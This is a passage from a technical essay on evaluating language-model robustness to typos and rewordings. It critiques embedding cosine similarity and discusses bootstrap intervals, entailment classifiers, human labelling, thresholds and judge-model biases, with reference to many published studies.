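Treating all 500 scores as independent gives the first row, which can be less than half the correct width. A method called the bootstrap avoids this problem if the tester resamples whole instructions:

1. Draw 100 instructions at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
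2. Keep all the clean and noisy outputs of each drawn instruction together.
3. Recalculate the two baselines, the clean-to-noisy similarity and the rescaled score.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

None of this requires new responses or embeddings. If an instruction appears twice in a draw, the tester should not pair it with its own copy when calculating the unrelated-pair baseline, because that would make the baseline too high.

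Published comparisons often lack such intervals. Flouro and Chadwick report that removing about a third of Qwen3-0.6B's parameters raised its agreement across rewordings from 29.6% to 31.6% on 50 maths prompts. If the scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, each average would have an interval of about ±3 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. On 50 factual prompts, agreement fell from 44.0% to 23.2%, and a drop that large is probably not due to chance.

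Hao's study shows the limits of collecting more responses to the same prompts. With 100 replies per message, Hao could measure the variation for each message precisely, but the study had only 61 messages. With a standard deviation of 0.09 between messages, the interval around a model's average is about ± 0.02. Without the conversation, the four models' averages differed by at most 0.03, and none of the other three models differed significantly from GPT-4o mini.

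With a fixed number of noisy outputs, it is usually better to use more instructions than more noisy versions of each. Suppose the instructions' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the scores for noisy versions of the same instruction have a standard deviation of 0.12. A thousand noisy outputs give an interval of ±0.013 if they come from 200 instructions with five versions each, but ±0.023 if they come from 50 instructions with twenty versions each. More instructions need more clean runs, but two per instruction are enough to estimate the average repeat-run baseline.

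## What embedding similarity misses

Cosine similarity may not reflect the changes that matter to a user. Two pieces of advice that contradict each other can score 0.96, while two equally good poems can score far lower. Repeat runs and confidence intervals can't detect this problem, because they only test whether noise lowered the average similarity by more than chance would.

### High scores that hide a real change

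Sentence embeddings often put "Do not take the tablets with food" close to its opposite, as word counts do. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People had rated the similarity of the headline and the paraphrase at 0.96 out of 1. The table shows the cosine similarities from five of the nine encoders.

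| Encoder | Headline and paraphrase | Headline and negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders gave the negation the higher score, and multilingual-e5 gave a tie.

The polar bear example is worse than average. Cao also negated one sentence from each pair in the large collection of rated sentences that Tacheny used for calibration. The paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time when people had rated the original pair 0.8 or higher, but only 48% of the time when they had rated it between 0.6 and 0.8. On that scale, 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, so the encoders score a reversal much like a missing detail.

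In a long sentence, a negation can change the score even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Encoders also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tests thirteen encoders on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question has two answers that differ only in the number, such as Alice owning 20% or 5%. An encoder passes if it places the correct answer closer to the question. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. One of the best encoders, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8 but only 49% on four-digit ones.

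That task is harder than a robustness test, because the encoder has to place 20% on the correct side of 15%, whereas a robustness test only has to detect that 5 mg became 50 mg. The result therefore doesn't prove that 5 mg and 50 mg have the same embedding, but it does suggest that the size of a drop in cosine similarity is a poor guide to the size of the numerical error.

Shared names can also hide errors. If one speech thanks Priya for training Tom and another thanks Tom for training Priya, the names and the subject are the same. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an encoder trained to keep restyled texts close to the original and to push away near-copies with altered facts. Even so, it ranked the restyled text above the near-copy in only 29% of pairs, and texts that shared many names could score high even when they got the relationships between those names wrong. The restyled texts averaged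 574 words and the near-copies 116, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure.

Many open-ended instructions also set limits on format or length, and a response can break them with little change to its content. A single missing bracket can make a data file unreadable. If a typo obscures "under 150 words" and the model tells the same anecdotes in 300 words, the cosine similarity may stay high, but a program that counts words would catch the breach. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) suggests that missed limits are common. It varied the word limits in 48 prompts and found that compliance was sensitive to these small changes, especially when the prompt asked for "around" a certain number of words. It did not measure embeddings, so it does not show how often cosine similarity would miss a breach.

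Embedding similarity can miss a single wrong step in a long response, such as a recipe that says to bake at 280 degrees instead of 180 but is otherwise the same. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found this problem when it used embeddings to detect false statements in answers based on retrieved documents. On one dataset, where the false answers were swapped in from other questions, the method had a false-positive rate of 0%. On another, where the false answers kept the topic and style of correct ones, the rate was 100%, meaning that the method flagged every correct answer as false. A tester who checks an encoder only on mismatched responses, such as a speech and a travel plan, would get similarly misleading good results.

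### Why topic and wording dominate

One embedding has to summarise the whole response, and most of what it records is what the response is about. Suppose an encoder used only three numbers, for topic, for whether the advice is for or against something, and for style:

- Clean output: (10, 1, 0)
- Negation: (10, −1, 0)
- Paraphrase: (10, 1, 3)

The cosine between the clean output and the negation is (100 − 1)/101 = 0.98. The cosine between the clean output and the paraphrase is 101/(√101 × √110) = 0.96. The negation reverses the sign of the number for the advice, but that number is so small compared with the number for the topic that the reversal lowers the cosine less than a change of style does. Real encoders don't keep these features in separate positions, but the arithmetic is similar.

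Training probably contributes to this imbalance. An encoder trained to tell a text's partner from 47 random alternatives can usually do so by topic alone, so it rarely has to detect a "not" or a changed number.

Embedding similarity depends on wording as well as topic. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a program that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The program flagged a rewrite if the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and scored 0.96.

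The cutoff was far too low, since every broken rewrite scored at least 0.83. A higher one would hardly have helped, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even the best cutoff, chosen after seeing which rewrites were broken, gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of broken rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones passed) of at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

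The next table shows how often a faithful rewrite scored higher than a broken one. Chance would give 0.5, and values below 0.5 mean the broken rewrites tended to score higher.

| Edit | Frias's original set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

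The exact values are unreliable because they come from only five faithful rewrites in the original set and ten in the other. The pattern still makes sense, because weakening "must" to "should" changes one word, while a faithful rewrite may change nearly every word.

Frias therefore built another set in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. On this set, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher between 79% and 90% of the time, although the audited program's encoder stayed near chance. With ten pairs in each group, this is only moderate evidence that embeddings can represent negation, contrary to the common belief that they can't. They represent it weakly, and differences in wording affect the similarity score more.

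How much this matters depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the clean and noisy outputs may be identical except for one phrase, and the score will then be close to 1 even if that phrase reverses the advice. With sampling, almost every pair of outputs differs in wording, whether or not the meaning changed. These pairs are closer to those in Frias's matched set, so a good encoder has a better chance of separating the reversals from the other pairs.

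### SAGE

In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested whether similarity measures rank harmless edits above edits that change the meaning. They used 48,531 news articles, biomedical papers and US bills, each with a summary. For the harmless edits, they capitalised letters at random, deleted every tenth character, or replaced vowels with digits, such as "e" with "3". To change the meaning, they shuffled a document's sentences or all its words. A good measure should place the harmless versions closest to the original, then the summary, then the shuffled versions.

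SAGE compared five commercial encoders with ROUGE and three other older measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The Levenshtein ratio is based on the character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and BM25 is a keyword-search score. The table also includes SAGE's tests of agreement with human judgments and sensitivity to inserted or deleted text. Higher is better in every column.

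| Measure | Ranking of edits | Human judgments | Inserted or deleted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.243 | 0.682 | 0.794 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.319 | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.229 | 0.668 | 0.757 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.011 | 0.654 | 0.794 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.070 | 0.648 | 0.789 |
| BM25 | 0.283 | 0.591 | 0.673 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.163 | 0.577 | 0.905 |
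| ROUGE | 0.178 | 0.568 | 0.875 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.333 | 0.532 | 0.857 |

No measure ranked the edits well. Goel and colleagues conclude that even the best one failed 67% of the time, but the paper defines the score in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of documents for which the measure ranks all the edits correctly. In the appendix, it is the average pass rate over three comparisons: harmless edit above summary, summary above shuffled text, and harmless edit above shuffled text. Several of the best scores on individual datasets are almost exactly one third, which suggests that those measures passed one comparison nearly every time and failed the other two. An encoder would get that score if it placed the shuffled text closest to the original, then the text with typos, then the summary.

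SAGE is also weaker evidence about negation and false facts than its main text suggests. The main text gives both as examples of meaning-changing edits, but the appendix lists only the two kinds of shuffling. An article with shuffled sentences still contains the same facts, so a high similarity to the original is not clearly a mistake. In a robustness test, the typos are in the instruction, and the responses being encoded are mostly clean. SAGE still suggests that encoders may be barely sensitive to order, which matters if noise leads a model to give the steps of a recipe in the wrong order.

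Jaccard similarity's lead in the last column comes partly from the scoring formula. Goel and colleagues inserted meaningless filler text, or deleted part of the document, and compared each similarity with an expected value:

expected similarity = 1 − *p*/(1 + *p*) = 1/(1 + *p*)

Here *p* is the amount inserted or deleted as a share of the original. If a document has 100 distinct words and the filler adds 50 new ones, the two versions share 100 of 150 words, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/1.5, exactly the expected value. The advantage disappears on deletions alone, where Jaccard similarity averaged 0.85 and Cohere's embed-v4.0 averaged 0.87.

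The evidence for embeddings is stronger in the human judgments. When people chose between two summaries, text-embedding-3-large matched their choice 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the best older measure. But its similarity scores reflected how well a summary covered its source better than whether it got the facts right. The scores had a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings of overall quality, 0.38 with coverage and 0.26 with factual accuracy, after converting from SAGE's scale, where 0.5 means no relationship.

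### Low scores without harm

The response to a noisy instruction can differ a lot from the original response and still be just as welcome. For example, the model might write a comic toast instead of a warm tribute, or a poem that takes a different view of autumn. Embedding similarity may also fall if the new response makes the same points in half the words.

A clarifying question can be better than a full response. If a typo turns "short speech" into "shirt speech", the model might ask which one the user wants. The question has little in common with a finished speech, so its similarity to the response to the clean instruction is low. The repeat-run baseline accounts for variation that already occurs between repeated runs on the clean instruction, but it does not account for the question, because the clean instruction gives the model no reason to ask it.

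*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested whether a large change in a response's text goes with a change in what the response does. The researchers gave six commercial models 50 programming problems and edited each problem in up to ten cumulative steps. They deleted words, swapped a key word such as "max" for "min", or replaced a common noun with obscure jargon. In some versions, they also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one. Each model wrote an explanation and a program, and the researchers ran the program on the problem's original tests.

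Each explanation's drift is the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between its embedding and that of the explanation for the unedited problem. More than half of the explanations that drifted by 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the tests, so a similarity of 0.70 or lower could look like a serious failure in a robustness test even when the program works.

However, a program that passes may have ignored an edit that should have changed it, because the tests were written for the original problem. When "characters" became "phonemes" in one problem, for instance, every model still split the text at the spaces. The overall pass rate under jargon edits was 56% with the descriptive function name and 46% without it. The pass rate of just over half among the explanations that drifted most is therefore about what we would expect if drift carried no information about the code.

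Some of the drift may also be ordinary variation between runs. Changing only the function's name raised the median distance from 0 to about 0.24, which Ismailov and Asanova call the biggest trigger of drift. But the 0 comes from comparing each explanation with itself. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and report no repeat-run baseline for the explanations, so a second run of the unedited problem might have produced much of that distance.

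### Why 0.9 has no fixed meaning

Tacheny explains that encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts point in similar directions. If the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines near 0. With 768 numbers per embedding, the typical deviation from 0 would be about 1/√768, or 0.04.

The documentation for one popular encoder, Hugging Face's *e5 large*, warns that its cosine similarities fall between about 0.7 and 1.0. In the forum thread Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user reports scores of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read" and 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound". The reply is that only the order of the scores matters. This is fair for a search engine, which needs to find the closest documents, but a robustness report that gives 0.9 as its main result relies on the absolute value.

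A simple model shows how much the encoder matters. Suppose unrelated texts have an average similarity of *b* because all embeddings share a common direction. If *s* is the similarity of the remaining parts, then

cosine = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*

This is the rescaling formula from BERTScore in reverse. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured *b* with random pairs of Reddit comments. They also cut 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and compared different comments of the same length.

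| Encoder | Random pairs | Comments cut to the same length |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | Rises from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 |
| BGE | 0.520 | Rises from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | Between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend |

If *s* is 0.5, the cosine is 0.96 with DeBERTa and 0.56 with mpnet. A cosine of 0.9 would be below average for two random comments with DeBERTa but would indicate close similarity with mpnet. DeBERTa is an extreme case because it was never trained to compare sentences. BGE was trained for this, but its scores still rise with length.

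Text length can even produce an apparent difference in similarity. Liu reported that conservatives' comments on one forum became more alike after late 2022, compared with liberals' comments on another. Liu and Shu later replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in content. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

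In a robustness test, text length mostly affects the unrelated-pair baseline. With BGE, a set of ten-word slogans would have a lower baseline than a set of 150-word product descriptions. If noise also makes a model's responses shorter, a baseline calculated from the longer clean outputs would be too high for them. The tester should report the lengths of the clean and noisy outputs and calculate the baseline from texts of similar length.

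*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) disputes the role of length and argues that the cause may be pooling and changes of subject within a text. Longer texts cover more subjects, and averaging over them makes their embeddings more similar. If so, a speech that repeats one point would be less affected than one that moves through five anecdotes. Longer responses would still need caution, because they usually cover more subjects.

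Length may affect the cosine more than *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concludes. The paper considers length alone unlikely to shift the cosine much. It correlated each of 368 numbers in the embeddings with the relative length of 4,410 texts and found that the correlations centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. But if length had no effect and the texts were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 1/√4,410, or 0.015, and many weak correlations can add up. Still, mpnet's nearly flat results show that some encoders are much less sensitive to length than others.

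A more basic objection is that cosine similarity can change even when a model's predictions don't. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for simple recommendation models, which learn one list of numbers for each user and one for each item. The model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their lists. In one common version, training can multiply a position by any nonzero number in all the item lists and divide it by the same number in all the user lists. This leaves the predictions the same but can change the cosines between items.

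For example, if a user's embedding is (1, 2) and two films' embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the user's dot products with the films are 3 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the films' first number by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 gives (1/3, 2) for the user and (3, 1) and (3, −1) for the films. The dot products are still 3 and −1, but the cosine between the films is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and nothing in the training data determines which cosine is right.

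Steck and colleagues prove the result only for these linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in larger neural networks. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem disappears when a model is trained on embeddings of length 1, because stretching one position would then change the training objective. I think this is right for most sentence encoders, since they learn from cosines, and Steck and colleagues also suggest training on cosine similarity as a solution. But the reply rules out only this one source of arbitrary scores, and an encoder such as e5 can still give the unrelated words "armadillo" and "read" a score of 0.79.

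### Whether a stable response is a good one

A model that refuses every instruction in the same words scores a perfect 1, just like the one that always replies "Happy to help!" The baselines reveal this problem because both are also 1, which makes the rescaled score 0 divided by 0. They don't reveal it if the model names the task in its refusal, as in "I can't write a retirement speech" and "I can't plan a trip to Hawaii". These refusals differ between instructions but stay the same when noise is added to an instruction, so the unrelated-pair baseline is below 1 and the rescaled score is a perfect 1.

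Occasional refusals raise the average too. Suppose a model refuses 30% of instructions, using the same words for the clean and noisy versions. Those pairs score 1.0, so if the rest average 0.86, the overall average is 0.90. A model that refuses more often can therefore seem more robust, which is another reason to count refusals separately.

Fixed responses can also score well against correct references. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that turn brain recordings into text, found that fixed outputs, which ignored the recording, earned non-trivial BERTScore values despite word error rates close to the maximum.

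A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more responses and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

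Tan and colleagues also tested a method that treats disagreement between samples as a warning sign. On inconsistent errors, it gave the wrong answer a stronger warning than a correct one 82% to 92% of the time. On self-consistent errors, this fell to 36% to 54%, or about chance. That failure follows largely from the definition, because a measure of disagreement can't detect errors on which every sample agrees. The stronger evidence is that these errors persist as models get larger.

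Scores based on correctness can make a model look robust when it isn't. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that a model can fail a question consistently while giving a different wrong answer each time. Output similarity is more likely to show that these answers differ.

Even so, agreement carries some information about correctness. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested whether correct responses resemble a model's other responses to the same question more than incorrect ones do. This was often true across eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. A plausible reason is that there are usually more ways to be wrong than right.

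The evidence that similar answers tend to be correct is weaker for open-ended text. The tests mainly used Jaccard similarity, and for tasks such as summarisation they counted a response as correct if it shared enough words with a reference. Both measures reward shared wording, so part of the link between similarity and correctness may come from the method. Some of the tests also pool many questions, and easy questions tend to produce answers that are both correct and similar.

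Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, tested whether agreement between response embeddings could improve results. They sampled up to 256 responses to each prompt, clustered the embeddings, and chose the response closest to the centre of the largest cluster. Compared with a random choice, this raised accuracy by up to 17 points on maths problems and up to 4 on programming problems, and raised ROUGE-1 by about one point on news summaries.

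This is better evidence than a correlation, because choosing by agreement produced better answers. It also shows that embeddings of whole solutions carry some information about correctness, even though they can miss a single wrong step. But the gain was smallest on summaries, the task most like ordinary open-ended writing. The researchers also compared responses from the same model to the same prompt. Their results suggest that a noisy output far from all the others is worth checking, but they don't show that a model with an average similarity of 0.95 writes better responses than one with 0.90.

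How well agreement between clean and noisy answers indicates correctness depends on how often the noise changes wrong answers. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 clean questions correctly. Adding typos leaves 90% of its correct answers unchanged, but only half of its wrong ones. Of the 82 unchanged answers, 72 (88%) are correct, while only 8 of the 18 changed answers (44%) were correct before the typos were added.

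Now suppose a better model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and its wrong answers are as stable as its correct ones. Typos leave 81 correct and 9 wrong answers unchanged. A stable answer is then correct 90% of the time, the same as the model's overall accuracy, so stability doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Tan and colleagues found a trend in this direction, in which a larger share of the remaining errors are self-consistent as models grow. Ontalvilla and colleagues likewise found smaller gains with larger models, although they suggest this is because those models had less room to improve.

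For poems and speeches, being close to the centre may not be desirable. The retirement speech most similar to fifty others is the most typical one, so it may sound familiar to the guests.

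## Checking the score against judgments of meaning

Embedding similarity is sometimes higher for a contradiction than for a paraphrase. How often this happens depends on the encoder, the task and the model's writing style, so a tester should measure it on the responses being evaluated. To do this, people read some of the output pairs and decide which ones mean the same thing. The tester can use their labels to decide how far to trust the score, where to set a threshold, and whether another method would work better.

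### Labelling a sample

1. Draw about 100 pairs of clean and noisy outputs at random, covering every task and kind of noise.
2. Write down what counts as equivalent.
3. Show each pair to two people, with the clean instruction but without the score. Shuffle the order so that they can't tell which output came from the noisy instruction.
4. Record how often the two people agree, and ask a third to settle the rest.
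5. Compare the labels with the similarity scores.

Equivalence is harder to define for some requests than others. Two pieces of advice about tablets are equivalent if a patient following either would do the same thing. Two good retirement speeches almost never mean the same thing, so a strict rule would count nearly every pair as different, even if neither instruction contained typos. For speeches, it is better to judge whether the noisy output still follows the clean instruction and, separately, whether it is worse than the clean output. The similarity score may predict only one of these judgments.

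People agree well on short factual answers. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, asked three volunteers to label pairs of answers as equivalent or not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.9. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

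Longer answers are harder to judge. Shomee and colleagues had pairs of annotators assess 50 answers about natural hazards. When they rated relevance from 1 to 10, the two annotators' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.22. If two readers often disagree, no automatic score can match them both. The annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether the sources supported the hazard that an answer named, but kappa was 0.67. Most answers got the same label, so chance agreement was about 76%, and (0.92 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76) = 0.67. A robustness test in which most pairs are equivalent has the same problem, so the tester should report kappa as well as the percentage.

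### Setting a threshold

Before choosing a threshold, it helps to know how well the score separates equivalent pairs from different ones. One measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random equivalent pair scores higher than a random different pair. Suppose three equivalent pairs score 0.95, 0.88 and 0.82, and two different pairs score 0.90 and 0.70. The equivalent pair scores higher in four of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

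Applying a threshold to the score classifies each pair as equivalent or different, and the mix of errors depends on the threshold chosen. In an invented example, people labelled 60 of 100 pairs as equivalent and 40 as different.

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs above the threshold | 57 | 42 |
| Equivalent pairs below it (false alarms) | 3 | 18 |
| Different pairs below it | 18 | 32 |
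| Different pairs above it (missed changes) | 22 | 8 |
| Total errors | 25 | 26 |

The total number of errors is almost the same at both thresholds, but the lower one misses more than half of the real changes. If a missed change is five times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in medical advice, the weighted totals are 5 × 22 + 3 = 113 at 0.80 and 5 × 8 + 18 = 58 at 0.90. If people with little time will read every flagged pair of speeches, the lower threshold may be better.

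The share of pairs above a threshold is a poor estimate of the share that are equivalent. It is 79% at 0.80 and 50% at 0.90, while the readers' figure is 60%. The error rates allow a correction:

estimated share equivalent = (share above − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the share of equivalent pairs that score above the threshold, and *f* is the share of different pairs that do. At 0.80, *t* is 57/60 = 0.95 and *f* is 22/40 = 0.55. If 70% of another model's pairs score above 0.80, the estimated share of equivalent pairs is (0.70 − 0.55)/(0.95 − 0.55), or about 38%. This assumes the error rates are the same for both models, which the tester can check by labelling some pairs from each.

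A hundred labels give only rough error rates. For example, missing eight of 40 changes in meaning is a 20% error rate, with a 95% interval of about ±12 points. The rates will also look too low if the tester picks the threshold and measures its errors on the same pairs, so it is safer to pick the threshold on half the pairs and measure its errors on the other half.

When noise rarely changes the meaning, a random sample contains only a handful of pairs that differ in meaning. The tester can then label extra low-scoring pairs and give them less weight. If 10% of all pairs score below 0.7 but 40% of the labelled ones do, each low-scoring pair gets a weight of 0.25 and every other pair 1.5. The extra labelling won't find reversals that score 0.96. To cover those, the tester can reverse a piece of advice or change a number by hand in some clean outputs, then count how many of the altered pairs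 fall below the threshold.

### A threshold from known paraphrases

Researchers can set a threshold without human labels. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether answers stay the same when an irrelevant sentence is added to the start of the prompt. For instance, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about a singer's 2019 EP. They wanted many different sentences for each question, so they needed a rule for discarding near-duplicates.

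GPT-4.1 wrote 50 paraphrases of each of 30 sentences. The researchers embedded the paraphrases with all-mpnet-base-v2 and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair within each group, for a total of 36,750 pairs. Five percent of the pairs scored below 0.8124, and the researchers used this value as the cut-off. A new sentence stayed in the pool only if its similarity to the sentences already there was below 0.8124.

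Wu and colleagues conclude that at most 5% of the sentences they kept are redundant paraphrases. This doesn't follow, because the percentile limits the fraction of paraphrases that pass to 5%, while their share of the kept sentences also depends on how many the model wrote. If 800 of 1,000 candidates were paraphrases, 5% of them, or 40, would pass. If all 200 new sentences passed too, 40 of the 240 kept sentences, or 17%, would be redundant.

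In a robustness test, the same cut-off would limit false alarms to about 5% if the outputs resembled those paraphrases. It would not limit missed changes, because the calculation included no pairs with different meanings. All 56 broken instructions in Frias's audit scored at least 0.83 and would have passed, although an encoder's scale affects such comparisons. The paraphrased sentences were also only about 5 to 15 words long. A tester who borrows the method should generate paraphrases of actual responses, embed them with the test's own encoder, and add some pairs with different meanings.

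Wu and colleagues did not use the cut-off to compare answers. For that they had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether two answers were essentially the same. They collected 30 answers with the extra sentences and 30 without, and calculated

consistency = 1 − (*R* + *R′* − 2*C*)/2

The bracketed expression is the gap introduced with the repeat-run baseline, but it uses the judge's 1 or 0 instead of a cosine. Consistency separated questions that a model usually got right from those it usually got wrong, with an average AUROC across 16 models of 0.873 on biographies and 0.823 on short factual questions. Agreement between repeated runs of the unchanged prompt scored nearly as high, at 0.858 and 0.792.

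These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a model that gives a different wrong answer every time has *R*, *R′* and *C* all equal to 0, so its consistency is 1. That is correct for robustness, since the added sentence changed nothing, but strange for a measure of credibility. Second, the comparison with rewording the question looks unreliable. On maths problems, the AUROC for rewording is exactly 0.020 below that for repeated runs for all 16 models, which is very unlikely if the two were measured separately.

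### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment classifier is a model that takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It should find that "Take the tablets with food" and "Swallow the pills during a meal" entail each other, and that "Do not take the tablets with food" contradicts both.

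The entailment test has to run in both directions. "The party is on Friday at six" entails "The party is on Friday", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one. If typos made the model leave out the time, a test in one direction could miss the omission.

Raj and colleagues combine the results for a whole set of responses into one score:

consistency = [1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ s(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

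Here *n* is the number of responses and *s* is any pairwise measure, such as the classifier's entailment score. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so it averages the two directions, whereas a strict test would require entailment in both. The sentences about the party would get 0.5 from the average and 0 from the strict test.

The score also falls quickly when a single response differs. If three of four responses are equivalent and the fourth isn't, only 6 of the 12 ordered pairs match, so consistency is 0.5. Two of the three noisy outputs match the clean output if the fourth response is a noisy one, but none do if it is the clean output. Consistency is the same in both cases, so the tester should report the comparison with the clean output separately.

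Raj and colleagues compared three pairwise measures with the volunteers' labels to see which measure best matched human judgment. They used an older OpenAI model's answers to reworded questions.

| Measure | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.73 |
| Paraphrase classifier | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 |

They also tried BERTScore, but its values were uniformly high and hardly differed between models. Entailment's advantage over word overlap is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one model and mostly short answers, and the comparison doesn't include the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings.

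The choice of measure also affects the level of the score. GPT-4's answers were 48.2% consistent by entailment and 66.4% by the paraphrase classifier. On 200 questions that call for long explanations, Llama 3 8B scored 8.4% by entailment, compared with 21.6% on the original, mostly short questions. The long answers may have been less consistent, but part of the drop probably comes from the measure, because a single extra detail in one of two explanations is enough to break strict entailment.

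Entailment doesn't suit speeches and poems well. "Please raise your glasses" is neither true nor false, and two warm tributes that tell different anecdotes don't entail each other. The classifier is more useful for advice, explanations and summaries, or when used only to find contradictions.

### Grouping responses by meaning

If the tester runs each instruction several times, they can sort the responses into groups by meaning. The first response starts a group. Each later response joins a group if it and the group's first member entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. Suppose a model answers a question about storing bread ten times without noise and ten times with it. Six of the clean responses recommend the freezer and four recommend a bread box, while four of the noisy responses recommend the freezer and six recommend a bread box. The share recommending the freezer is 20 percentage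 points lower with noise, but with only ten runs each, a difference this small could easily be chance.

A related measure, semantic entropy, calculates how evenly the responses are spread over the groups:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is each group's share. It would miss the shift entirely, because a six-to-four split and a four-to-six split have the same entropy. For a robustness test, the shares themselves are more informative.

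Grouping can also depend on the order of the responses. A vague answer may match two specific ones that don't match each other, so whether all three end up in one group depends on which came first. Running the procedure again with the responses shuffled shows how much the order affects the groups.

### Judge models

A judge model is more flexible than a classifier because it can apply a written definition of equivalence. LatticeFlow, a company with a platform for evaluating AI systems, publishes such a definition for its *Text Robustness* test. The test rewords questions or adds typos, odd capitals and spacing. The judge then compares the response to each altered question with the response to the original.

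| Score | Rubric |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Same core facts and constraints, no contradictions |
| 0.5 | Same general topic, but meaningful differences in content or completeness |
| 0.0 | Contradictory information, different numbers or decisions, or no answer |

This rubric covers many of the changes that embeddings miss, such as altered doses and reversed decisions. But LatticeFlow defines the overall result as the fraction of responses that are equivalent, which leaves it unclear how to count a score of 0.5. If 70 responses score 1.0, 20 score 0.5 and 10 score 0.0, the fraction that are fully equivalent is 0.70, but the average score is 0.80.

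The rubric suits questions with factual answers. A comic toast would score at most 0.5 against a warm tribute, however good it was. A clarifying question scores 0.0, as in LatticeFlow's example of a model that asks what "boyling poit" means. That is fair when the meaning is obvious, but less fair when a typo has made the request ambiguous. Since the judge only compares two responses with each other, the model that refuses everything would again get the top score.

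The judge model also rewords the questions. If it fails to detect that a rewording changed a question's meaning, it may give the tested model a lower score for answering the new question correctly. Using one model to reword and another to judge would reduce this risk.

### Errors that judges make

A judge may favour whichever response it reads first. This can bias robustness tests, because testers can easily list the clean output first every time. In an invented example, a judge compares speeches written from the clean and noisy versions of 100 instructions. It picks the clean speech 75 times when that speech comes first, but only 45 times when it comes second. The average, 60%, is a better estimate than the 75% or 45% that a tester would have reported from one order alone. Using both orders doubles the number of judgments. Whenever the verdict changes with the order, the tester can count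 the pair as a tie.

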